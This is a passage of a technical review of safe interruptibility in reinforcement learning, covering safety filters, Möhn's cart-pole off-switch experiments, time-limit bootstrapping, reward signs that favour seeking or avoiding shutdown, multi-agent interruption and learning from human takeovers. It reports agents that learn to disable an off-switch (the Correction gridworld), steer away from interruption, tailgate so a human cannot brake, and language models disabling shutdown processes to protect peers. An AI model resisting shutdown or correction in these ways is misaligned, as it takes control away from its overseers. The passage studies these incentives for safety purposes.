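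Deep learners with continuous actions have a further problem that doesn't appear with a small table of actions. If a filter replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all lead to the same result, so an accurate critic gives them all the same value. In Markgraf and colleagues' simulated quadrotor example, a deterministic policy never reached the safe set over 50 updates because the critic showed no improvement in that direction. Making the filter part of the policy creates a similar problem, because small changes to an unsafe action often leave the filtered action unchanged and so produce no learning signal. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the filter switches to a fixed fallback and the executed action no longer depends on the policy.

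The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter overrides an action, often in proportion to the squared distance between the chosen and executed actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. The penalty is meant to give the agent a reason to avoid overrides, which is harmless as long as the agent can avoid them only by choosing safer actions. In terms of the warehouse example, the penalty lowers H, the value of an interrupted run. If the robot could reach the filter's off switch, the penalty would make it worth giving up more reward to disable the filter.

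## Cart-pole learners whose episodes are cut short

Many stop buttons end the episode rather than replacing an action as a safety filter does. Richard Möhn tested how learners respond to this in cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the learner has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart.

### Möhn's experiments

The learner pushes the cart left or right at every step and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls. The track runs from −2.4 to 2.4, and the cart starts near the centre. Möhn compared this task with OffSwitchCartpole, which has the same physics but ends the episode with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moves more than 1.0 units to the right. There is no button to disable, so the learner can avoid interruption only by keeping the cart from going that far right.

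Möhn trained Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning on both versions, using weighted sums of features instead of tables. In each training round, the learner started from scratch and ran 200 episodes of at most 500 steps. He ran at least 156 rounds for each combination of learner and task, and recorded the cart's position at every step. The interrupted runs have no steps after the cart crosses the line, so he discarded those steps from the uninterrupted runs.

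| Learner | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |

Both learners kept the cart further left when interruptions were possible, as one would expect if they had learned avoidance, but Möhn draws no conclusion from these figures. He had already withdrawn the conclusion of an earlier notebook, *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, in which he reported that interrupted Sarsa(λ) spent four to six times as many steps left of the centre, and interrupted Q-learning two to three times as many. Stuart Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire had pointed out flaws in his method, and his results also changed from run to run. In the five runs listed in that notebook, interruptions moved Sarsa(λ)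 left in three and right in two, and moved Q-learning left in four and right in one.

The revised experiment used ten times as much data, but Möhn still wasn't sure that the distributions had settled. The Q-learning distribution was fairly stable for six million steps and then started changing again.

A rough calculation supports his caution. Steps within a round depend on one another, while the rounds are independent. The differences of 0.060 for Sarsa(λ) and 0.087 for Q-learning would be only 1.3 and 1.7 standard errors if all the variation in position lay between rounds, but they would be strong evidence if most of it lay within rounds. Möhn doesn't report how much of the variation lies between rounds and how much within them.

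He also doubted that discarding the steps after a crossing made the comparison fair. The uninterrupted learner still trains on those steps, so it gets more practice per episode, and that alone could lead it to a different policy. The interrupted learners' narrower spread is also ambiguous. Avoiding positions near the line would narrow the spread and move the mean to the left, but so would other changes in how the learner balances the pole.

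The figures also cannot show which update rule leads to more avoidance, because the code gives the two rules different discount factors. Sarsa(λ) used 0.99 and Q-learning used 0.999, so Q-learning gave more weight to what it would lose in the distant future.

### Why off-policy learning gives no protection

The theorem showing that Q-learning is safely interruptible applies only to interruptions that override the learner's chosen action. In OffSwitchCartpole, the learner chooses to push right, the cart moves right across the line, and the episode ends. The chosen and executed actions are the same, so the designer can't hide the interruption by logging one instead of the other. The stop is part of the environment, like the pole falling over, so Q-learning learns the value of the best policy in an environment where crossing the line ends the episode.

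Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. A learner that could balance the pole forever would have a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If the cart is just short of the line and a push to the left keeps it there, that push is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A push to the right that takes the cart over the line earns 0 and ends the episode, so its target is 0. Q-learning and Sarsa give the same target for this push because they differ only in how they value the next state, and a final step has no next state.

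Sarsa and Q-learning can still differ about the steps that lead up to an interruption. Sarsa's estimates include the effects of its own random pushes, which sometimes carry the cart over the line, so it has a reason to stay further from the line than Q-learning does, as in the cliff-walking example. Both have a reason to steer away early, because an interruption k steps ahead lowers the return by 100 × 0.99ᵏ, or about 37 points when k = 100.

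Cart-pole is a weak test of avoidance. A learner that balances well near the centre seldom reaches the line, whether or not crossing it ends the episode. It therefore loses little reward to interruptions, which leaves little avoidance to measure.

### Final states and time limits

The target for crossing the line is 0 only if the software marks the last step as final. If the learner instead keeps its estimate of future reward, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for time limits, a push over the line is worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. That is 1 point less than a push to the left, because the software gives no reward for the step that crosses the line. If it gave the usual 1 point, the two pushes would be worth the same. A single line of code therefore determines whether the learner gains 100 points by avoiding the interruption or at most 1.

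Pardo and colleagues showed the effect of this choice on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which they trained with PPO. When they treated the time limit as a real ending and gave the robot a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because falling over no longer mattered. When they bootstrapped past the limit instead, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly for two other simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

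Hopper learned to ignore what happens after the stop, like the racing car that has no reason to avoid a crash just past the finish. Pardo and colleagues reduce this to a two-state problem. The agent can wait for no reward, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 point at every later step. If the agent knows when the episode will end, its best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment. If the learner instead bootstraps past the end with a discount of 0.99 and correctly values the trap at −100, jumping is worth 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, and the agent has no reason to jump. A robot that knows when its operator will stop it could similarly act in ways that cause damage after the stop if its designer treated the stop as final.

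Bootstrapping past a stop works only if the learner can reliably estimate what would have followed. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the learner gets enough experience. In OffSwitchCartpole, crossing the line always ends the episode, so no learner finds out what it could earn on the other side. A learner that stores its values in a table would keep the initial values there, while one that generalizes would have to guess from positions further left.

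OffSwitchCartpole marks the interruption in the observation, which creates a further problem. Möhn's code doubles the number of weights for this task, apparently to keep one set for marked observations and another for ordinary ones. All weights start at 0, and no action begins from a marked observation, so the marked set would stay at 0. Bootstrapping from a marked observation would then give the same target as treating it as a final state. To avoid this, a designer would have to take the estimate from the same position without the mark.

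### The sign of the reward

As with the parcel robot, reversing the sign of the reward reverses the incentive. If the cart-pole learner lost 1 point per step instead of earning 1, carrying on forever would be worth −100 points, and crossing the line would avoid that loss.

| Reward per step | Carrying on | Stop treated as final | Stop treated as a time limit | Incentive if the stop is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
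| +1 | 100 | 0 | 99 | avoid it |
| −1 | −100 | 0 | −99 | seek it |

In a task without endings, a designer can add the same constant c to every reward without changing which policy is best, because every value changes by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If the agent can end the task, it receives the constant only until the task ends, so a positive constant favors continuing and a negative one favors stopping.

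Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for AIXI, an idealized, uncomputable agent that weighs every computable explanation of its surroundings. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent maximizing reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

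Martin and colleagues show that a version of the agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Changing the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. They suggest that this might serve as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk.

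AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, but it can't learn from its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated probability of death approaches zero along the course of action it takes, however dangerous that course is. Möhn's learners don't have this problem, because they keep their weights when an episode ends and continue learning in the next one.

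Designers can introduce a bias towards or against stopping even when they don't choose the rewards themselves. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for actions that resemble the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observe that such methods often default to a reward of 0 for everything after an episode ends. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, the common reward −log(1 − D) is never negative and so favours staying in the episode, while log D, also common, is never positive and so favours ending it.

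Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the bias with an expert that walks from state s₁ to s₂ and then to a goal. A learner could go back from s₂ to s₁ once before finishing. The step back earns about 0, since the expert never takes it, but it lets the learner collect the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ again. They take D to be 1/2 for that move and 2/3 for the move to the goal. With natural logarithms and a discount of 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the learner earns more by delaying the end of the episode than by imitating the expert.

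In another test they fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the reward contained no information about the expert. Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned 0.69 for every step it stayed upright. A third reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the learner's actions, so the rewards tend to be negative and agents often learn to end episodes early.

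The proposed remedy is to also learn a reward r_end for the state after the ending. The value of the last step becomes r + γr_end/(1 − γ). In the cart-pole example, setting r_end to 1 would give 0 + 0.99 × 1/0.01 = 99, the same as bootstrapping past the stop. This resembles Armstrong's compensatory rewards, and a wrong r_end again gives the learner a reason to avoid or seek the ending. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, the uncorrected method failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected one quickly learned to imitate them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) proposes a different reward function, also for tasks that can end in more than one way.

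### A constant chance of ending

An operator who ends the episode with the same probability p after every step, wherever the cart is, only lowers the learner's effective discount factor, as in the parcel robot's case. If the learner treats the stop as final, the value of a state is

V(s) = r + γ[(1 − p)V(s′) + p × 0] = r + γ(1 − p)V(s′).

The effective discount factor is therefore γ(1 − p). The table shows the effect for γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step.

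| Chance of a stop per step | Effective discount | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.970 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 9.2 |

Adding a constant to every reward changes all values by the same amount, so neither side of the track becomes more attractive, and the sign of the reward doesn't matter if nothing else can end the episode.

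The learner prefers quick rewards to slow ones because the end of an episode takes away whatever reward it has yet to collect. Armstrong and O'Rourke's result for unriggable events might suggest that the learner should behave as if the stop were impossible, but the result does not apply here because it requires a fixed reward for the event.

Pardo and colleagues describe a small grid where a time limit has this effect. One corner has a reward of 50 and the opposite corner a reward of 20, each move loses 1 point, and the episode ends after three steps. The starting cell and the training moves are random, so about a third of the moves from cells not next to a goal are the last in their episode. Q-learning without a clock values such a cell at −1 plus (2/3)γ times the value of the best neighbouring cell. With γ = 0.99, the effective discount is 0.66.

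In a cell two moves from the smaller reward and five from the larger, this formula gives 11.5 for going to the smaller reward and 6.9 for the larger. If the learner bootstraps past the time limit, the values are 17.8 and 43.1. This agrees with the training results of Pardo and colleagues, in which the ordinary learner always headed for the nearest goal and the one that bootstrapped past the limit went for the larger reward.

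If the chance of a stop depends on the cart's position, so does the effective discount. Suppose the operator has a 1 per cent chance per step of ending the episode when the cart is on the left side of the track and a 2 per cent chance when it is on the right. At 1 point per step, staying left is worth 50 and staying right is worth 34, so the learner should stay left. At −1 point per step, the values are −50 and −34, so it should stay right, where it is more likely to be stopped. OffSwitchCartpole is an extreme case in which the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the line.

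### The Correction gridworld

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) built a gridworld called Correction in which an agent can earn reward only by preventing a shutdown. The agent can move in four directions or wait, and it receives 1 point for reaching a goal. Unless it disables the off-switch by touching it within two steps, the episode ends before it can reach the goal. As in the off-switch gridworld, a hidden score subtracts 2 points if the agent disables the switch. An agent that disables it and reaches the goal therefore scores −1, while one that accepts the shutdown scores 0.

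A standard Q-learning agent disabled the switch. Its return is 0 if it lets the shutdown happen and positive if it disables the switch and reaches the goal. It therefore has an incentive to disable the switch however long the detour, provided it can still reach the goal in time. The follow-up post *Attainable Utility Preservation* gives the same explanation and adds that the level has only about 19 states. Random exploration soon finds the switch in a grid that small.

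Rainbow left the button alone in Leike and colleagues' grid because it learned from the executed action and half the episodes contained no interruption. In Correction, the shutdown ends every episode in which the agent leaves the switch alone. Treating the shutdown as a time limit wouldn't be enough, because no episode reaches the goal with the switch still working, so the learner would be bootstrapping from an estimate not based on any experience. The designer would also need to include episodes without a shutdown, so that the learner could find out what it would have earned without one.

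Turner and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent several randomly generated auxiliary reward functions and penalizes actions that change how well it could do on them, compared with waiting:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s).

The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in the auxiliary Q-values. The scale makes the penalty comparable between situations, and λ sets its weight. The idea is that disabling an off-switch changes the agent's prospects for almost any goal.

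The model-free version of AUP still disabled the switch because the penalty for doing so was small. For example, if an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on and the discount is 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1.

The version that left the switch alone was a planner with a perfect model of the grid. It compared disabling the switch with waiting several steps, long enough for the shutdown to happen. It also had to penalize gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, because avoiding shutdown increases that ability. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, the planner disabled the switch. The model-free version left the switch alone only with λ above 1, but at those values the penalty for ending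 an episode is larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent stopped going to the goal in the other gridworlds too.

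## Groups of learners in which one is interrupted

In all the cases so far, people interrupted the same agent that was learning. When several agents learn side by side, interrupting one changes what the others experience, so the others can learn to prevent or provoke interruptions of that agent.

### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two self-driving cars. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for fast progress and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, while Bob never touches his controls. But Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, and Adam then can't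 slow down even when he needs to because of snow.

Suppose Bob's car earns 1 per step at full speed and 0 when Adam brakes, and loses 0.1 for driving too close. If Adam brakes on a share p of the steps, keeping a safe distance earns 1 − p on average and tailgating earns 0.9. Tailgating earns more once p exceeds 10 per cent. This is the same break-even condition as in the warehouse example, except that p now measures how often a person interrupts a different agent.

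As in cart-pole, logging executed actions doesn't help, because Bob's car executes every action it chooses. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in *Deep Safety* that a group can come to resist interruption even if each agent is indifferent to its own interruptions.

When agents compete, one can gain from another's interruption. Suppose two robots race for a parcel worth 10 points and each gets it half the time, so each expects 5. If an operator stops robot A whenever robot B drives close to it, B can crowd A and always get the parcel. B loses 1 point for driving close, so it can earn 9. El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a case in which Adam maliciously brakes to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit.

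### A condition on every update

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares the agent's policy with the best one in the limit of training. In a group, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and they are still learning. Their policies may never settle, even on a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop this comparison and place a condition on each learning step.

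Their dynamic safe interruptibility has two requirements. The agents must be able to try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often, even as θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption, approaches 1. And for every agent i at every step,

P(Qᵢ′ | Q₁, …, Q_m, s, a, θ) = P(Qᵢ′ | Q₁, …, Q_m, s, a),

where Q₁ to Q_m are the tables of the m agents before the step, Qᵢ′ is agent i's table after it, s is the state and a is the action whose value the agent updates. Once all of these are known, θ must make no difference to the probability of any particular update.

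This definition neither implies the original one nor follows from it. A learner that explores but never changes its table satisfies the new definition without learning anything. A version of Q-learning that halves its learning rate on interrupted steps can still converge to the optimal values, but it violates the new definition because θ affects the size of its updates.

The condition also does not restrict how often each update happens. If interruptions keep sending the agents to one part of the environment, the entries for that part change more often. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that this can bias the group towards one equilibrium when several are possible.

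### Two robots and a heavy crate

Whether a group meets the condition depends on what its members observe. A joint-action learner observes every agent's actions and keeps a separate value for each combination of them. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

Suppose robots A and B can each lift a heavy crate or sort boxes. If both lift, each earns 1. A robot that lifts alone earns 0, and sorting always earns 0.6. There is only one state, so no future reward enters the update. After both robots have learned to lift, an operator begins to override A, sending it to sort on half the steps, but nobody interrupts B.

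If B is an independent Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, the first override lowers its value for lifting from 1 to 0.9. Five overrides in a row lower it to 0.59, just below the value of sorting. In the long run, the value fluctuates around 1 − θ = 0.5, so B stops lifting.

A's own value estimates do not change at first. It correctly records that sorting earns 0.6 on the forced steps, and it still earns 1 for lifting on the other steps. But after B switches to sorting, A lifts alone and earns 0, so A switches too. Both now earn 0.6 instead of 1, and this loss can continue after the interruptions stop. If each robot lifts only when exploring, on 5 per cent of its steps, the other earns an average of 0.05 from lifting, which is less than the 0.6 from sorting.

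Q-learning is off-policy, but this protects B only from overrides of its own actions. Its update takes the maximum over B's possible next actions, but it uses the observed reward and next state without correcting for A's action, which affects both. An independent learner therefore cannot distinguish an override of its partner from a change in the environment.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that independent Q-learners aren't dynamically safely interruptible, using a similar game. Two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent also prefers 1, it plays 0 only when it is free and explores, so the first agent is rewarded for playing 0 with probability (1 − θ)ε/2. With ε = 0.1, this probability falls from 5 per cent without interruptions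 to 0.5 per cent at θ = 0.9, so the first agent's update depends on θ.

A joint-action learner in B's place keeps separate values for lifting with A (1) and lifting while A sorts (0). The overrides change how often B updates each entry, but neither value. More generally, by Theorem 2, joint-action learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if, given the state, the joint action and the tables, θ affects neither the update formula nor the data. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

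The table leaves out exploration and shows what B learns when the operator overrides A half the time.

| How B learns | Value of lifting | Value of sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no interruptions | 1 | 0.6 |
| Independent, A overridden | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Joint-action, A overridden | 1 if A lifts, 0 if A sorts | 0.6 |
| Independent, interrupted steps discarded | 1 | 0.6 |

The theorem covers the values but not how B uses them to choose an action. If B predicts A's next action from how often A has lifted so far, it expects A to lift half the time and goes to sort, even though its table is correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that anticipating other agents makes the policy depend on interruptions again, and would extend the condition to everything the policy uses. They suggest choosing actions by minimax, which picks the action with the best worst case regardless of what the others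 are likely to do. In the crate example, minimax would make B sort even if nobody ever interrupted A.

Joint-action tables also grow quickly with the number of robots. With ten robots and four actions per robot, each table needs 4¹⁰ (about a million) entries per state, whereas an independent learner's table needs four.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

For independent learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a shared signal that indicates after each step whether an interruption policy controlled any agent. If one did, all the agents discard the step. If an agent ignored the button, the step stays in the data. B then updates its value for lifting only on steps when A chose its own action, and the value stays at 1. Bob's car would discard the steps on which Adam braked and would have no reason to tailgate. Theorem 4 states that independent learners with this pruning, a neutral rule and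 enough exploration are dynamically safely interruptible.

Pruning removes single steps, which avoids the bias from deleting whole interrupted episodes. But it can introduce a different bias unless the interruption is independent of both the step's outcome and the actions the agents were about to choose. The interruption is independent of both in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, because each agent receives the interruption signal before it chooses an action, and whether it obeys is random.

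The condition fails if the operator waits to see the outcome before deciding whether to interrupt. Suppose the crate slips on half of all joint lifts. A failed lift earns 0 and a successful one earns 1, so lifting is worth 0.5 on average. If the operator presses the button whenever the crate slips, pruning removes exactly the failed lifts. The robots then estimate from the remaining data that lifting is worth 1, and they keep lifting a crate they should leave alone.

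Pruning also fails when a safety filter inspects the proposed action before deciding whether to block it. Suppose A chooses to lift 95 per cent of the time and the filter blocks 95 per cent of those attempts. After pruning, the data contain the 4.75 per cent of steps on which A lifted and the 5 per cent on which it chose to sort. B therefore sees A lifting about 49 per cent of the time and values lifting at 0.49, although it would be worth 0.95 without the filter. For pruning to work, an operator would have to decide whether to interrupt before the agents choose their actions, but many real overrides are reactions to what an agent is doing.

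Pruning also discards data. If operators interrupt each of m agents independently with probability θ, pruning keeps only (1 − θ)ᵐ of the steps. With θ = 0.9, that is 1 per cent for two agents and 0.1 per cent for three.

Exploration has a similar problem, because a rare combination of actions may require all agents to be free and to explore at the same moment. One schedule in the paper sets both ε and 1 − θ proportional to 1/n^(1/m) after n visits to a state. This appears to decrease too fast, for the same reason as 1/n did for a single agent. If operators interrupt all the agents on every visit, the chance of such a combination is proportional to (ε(1 − θ))ᵐ, which shrinks like 1/n². Using 1/n^(1/(2m)) for both would fix this, but the agents would then obey less reliably. If the constants of proportionality are 1, the probability of ignoring the 10,000th press rises from 1 per cent for a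 single agent to 10 per cent for each of two agents and 63 per cent for each of ten. The paper also gives the logarithmic schedule used for single agents, which avoids this dependence on the number of agents.

The signal may be hard to arrange. The same referee noted that cars of different brands may not exchange information. The published version of the paper concedes that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that don't communicate, and suggests that cars would need common rules for communicating.

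### Tests and recent work

El Mhamdi and colleagues report no experiments, and no later test of their pruning method seems to have appeared. Claims made for the method at the time went further than the theorems. In *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, Brouet (2017) quotes Maurer, a co-author, as saying that it can work however complicated the system is and for any type of interruption. The proofs cover agents that keep tables and interruptions that override actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that learners using neural networks may overfit to the states that interruptions push them into, and suggest replaying experience from long uninterrupted stretches more often.

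Recent experiments on teams mostly have the opposite aim of making agents adapt when a teammate stops working. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a separate program to choose which agent's actions to override, and when, to do the most damage. The program is penalised for each override, so it saves them for critical moments. In a traffic simulation it intervened mainly at intersections and at the entry and exit points. The teammates keep the overridden steps in their data and learn the best response to them. Mguni and colleagues report gains in final performance of up to 116.7 per cent in a StarCraft combat benchmark and 44.6 per cent in a foraging game.

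In the crate example, such training would teach B to sort whenever A is likely to fail. This is sensible if A has a faulty motor, but if an operator is stopping A for safety, it is what pruning is meant to prevent. A designer who wants B to adapt to faults but not to safety interruptions would have to flag only the interruptions, much as a single agent's log must record an off switch differently from whisky.

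Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, study drones that collect data from sensors on the ground and sometimes drop out permanently. Their software discards the empty records of a lost drone but keeps those of the remaining drones, which therefore learn from experience in a smaller team. Each trained policy performed about equally well at all the failure rates tested. Training with failures did not consistently help, perhaps because the drones had already trained in teams of different sizes.

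The way these drones learn from losing a teammate could still affect what they avoid. One network estimates a single value for the whole team, but each drone contributes its own target, and the target of a drone that has just failed leaves out all future reward. If the network minimizes squared error, it learns the average of the targets. With four drones and a future team reward of 40, one failure would lower the average by 10, even if the other three could do all the remaining work. If failures were more likely in some places, the team would have an exaggerated reason to avoid those places. An earlier algorithm, MA-POCA, also credits an agent for reward that its team earns after it has gone. Lamenza and colleagues found no evidence that lacking this credit caused practical problems in their task.

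Other recent work uses similar terms for different problems. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses influence diagrams to predict how guiding agents will change a whole group's behaviour, and its interventions are meant to affect the other agents. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) notes that researchers have studied interruptibility less in groups that deliberate in language. All the language models evaluated in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* acted to protect other models, using methods that included disabling shutdown processes. But this doesn't show that a model learned to do so because it lost reward in training whenever somebody stopped its partner.

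## Robots and vehicles trained with human takeovers

Most of the designs so far try to keep interruptions from changing what a learner does. Engineers who train robots and vehicles often want the learner to change in response to takeovers, which are interruptions in which a person takes the controls. A safety driver takes the wheel because the car is about to leave its lane, so a car that learns to need fewer takeovers should also drive better. Whether a learner improves by avoiding takeovers depends on when people step in and on whether it can prevent takeovers in ways other than doing the task better.

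### Distance driven before a takeover

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The policy used images from one camera to set the steering angle and speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver steered, braked or pressed the emergency stop. The return therefore grew with the distance the car covered before a takeover.

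The car learned with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy method in which the policy learns to choose the actions that a critic rates highest. As in OffSwitchCartpole, off-policy learning did not prevent interruptions from affecting the learned policy, because the critic's value estimates included no reward after a takeover. The discount factor was 0.9, so driving forever at a constant speed v would be worth 10v. A takeover 20 steps ahead lowers that value by 12 per cent, and one 50 steps ahead lowers it by only 0.5 per cent, so the car had a strong incentive to avoid imminent takeovers but almost none to avoid distant ones.

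| Policy | Training | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | no takeover | 0 |

These are the best results for each method, so they don't show how reliably the training works.

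Some takeovers were unrelated to the car's driving, as when another driver needed the road. The safety driver could then choose an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Discarding whole episodes makes the driving look worse than it is, because long, faultless runs are more likely to meet traffic. Suppose the car makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and meets another vehicle on 1 per cent. The episodes that are kept last 50 steps on average and all end in a mistake, so the mistake rate appears to be 2 per cent. Keeping every episode and treating the encounters like time limits would avoid this error.

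Kendall and colleagues warn that a car trained in this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. They also note that takeovers become rarer as the car improves, which leaves it less to learn from. Staying parked would be the simplest way to avoid takeovers, but a parked car gets no reward.

### The takeover as the penalty

When people correct a robot during training, engineers often have it imitate the corrections. The best-known method is DAgger. Its variant HG-DAgger lets a person take over when the robot goes wrong, and trains the robot to copy what the person did. The robot's performance then depends on the person's skill. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but it should learn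 to avoid such situations.

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) learns from when a person makes a correction, regardless of how good the correction is. The learner receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. The data also include the steps when the person was in control.

In the off-switch gridworld, Rainbow ignored the interruptions because its log recorded the executed action. RLIF is also off-policy, but it penalizes the step before the override, when the robot executed the action it had chosen. The designer deliberately gives the robot an incentive to avoid interruptions, the same incentive that safe interruptibility is meant to remove.

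Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. In one version, the expert used a separate estimate of how good each action was to compare its own action with the robot's. If its own was better by more than a margin δ, the expert stepped in with a high probability, such as 95 per cent. Otherwise it stepped in with a low probability, such as 5 per cent. In another version, the expert stepped in at random. In the table, a score of 100 matches a good reference policy.

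| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
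| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot can thus learn to walk well from an expert who walks badly, if the expert can recognize bad walking. This assumption favours the method, and Luo and colleagues found that scores fell when the expert's judgement became less accurate. Some robots still did well with random takeovers, which give no information about which actions are bad. This is probably because the data contained a skilled expert's actions, while the robot's own actions were penalized.

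RLIF was also tested on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a success rate of 95 per cent.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

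V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the expert's policy, and V_ref is the value of the reference policy by which the expert judges the learner. ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from the expert's. If γ is 0.99 and the actions always differ, the last term is 100δ. So if the expert tolerates a small loss on each step, the learner may end up with a much worse policy. The proof also assumes that the expert would not interrupt a policy like their own.

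With RLIF's rewards, a parked car would get a return of 0, the highest possible, unless the safety driver also took over whenever the car stood still.

### What the interruptions leave open

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies this weakness with a simulated lunar lander. In one experiment, a rule stops the lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. A learner trained with RLIF's penalty stayed away from the ground and never landed.

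Their analysis describes a policy by how it divides its time. For each state s and action a, let

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t. These numbers add up to 1, and early steps count for more than late ones. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the operator stops the agent after action a in state s, the policy's rate of interruption is the sum of d(s, a)φ(s, a) over all states and actions.

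The possible values of d form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The interruption rate is a linear function of d, so the values with the lowest rate make up one face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or a large flat side. If the operator stops every action that differs from the best policy, only that policy has the lowest rate. But a huge number of policies, many of them useless, share the lowest rate if the operator objects to only one action in one state.

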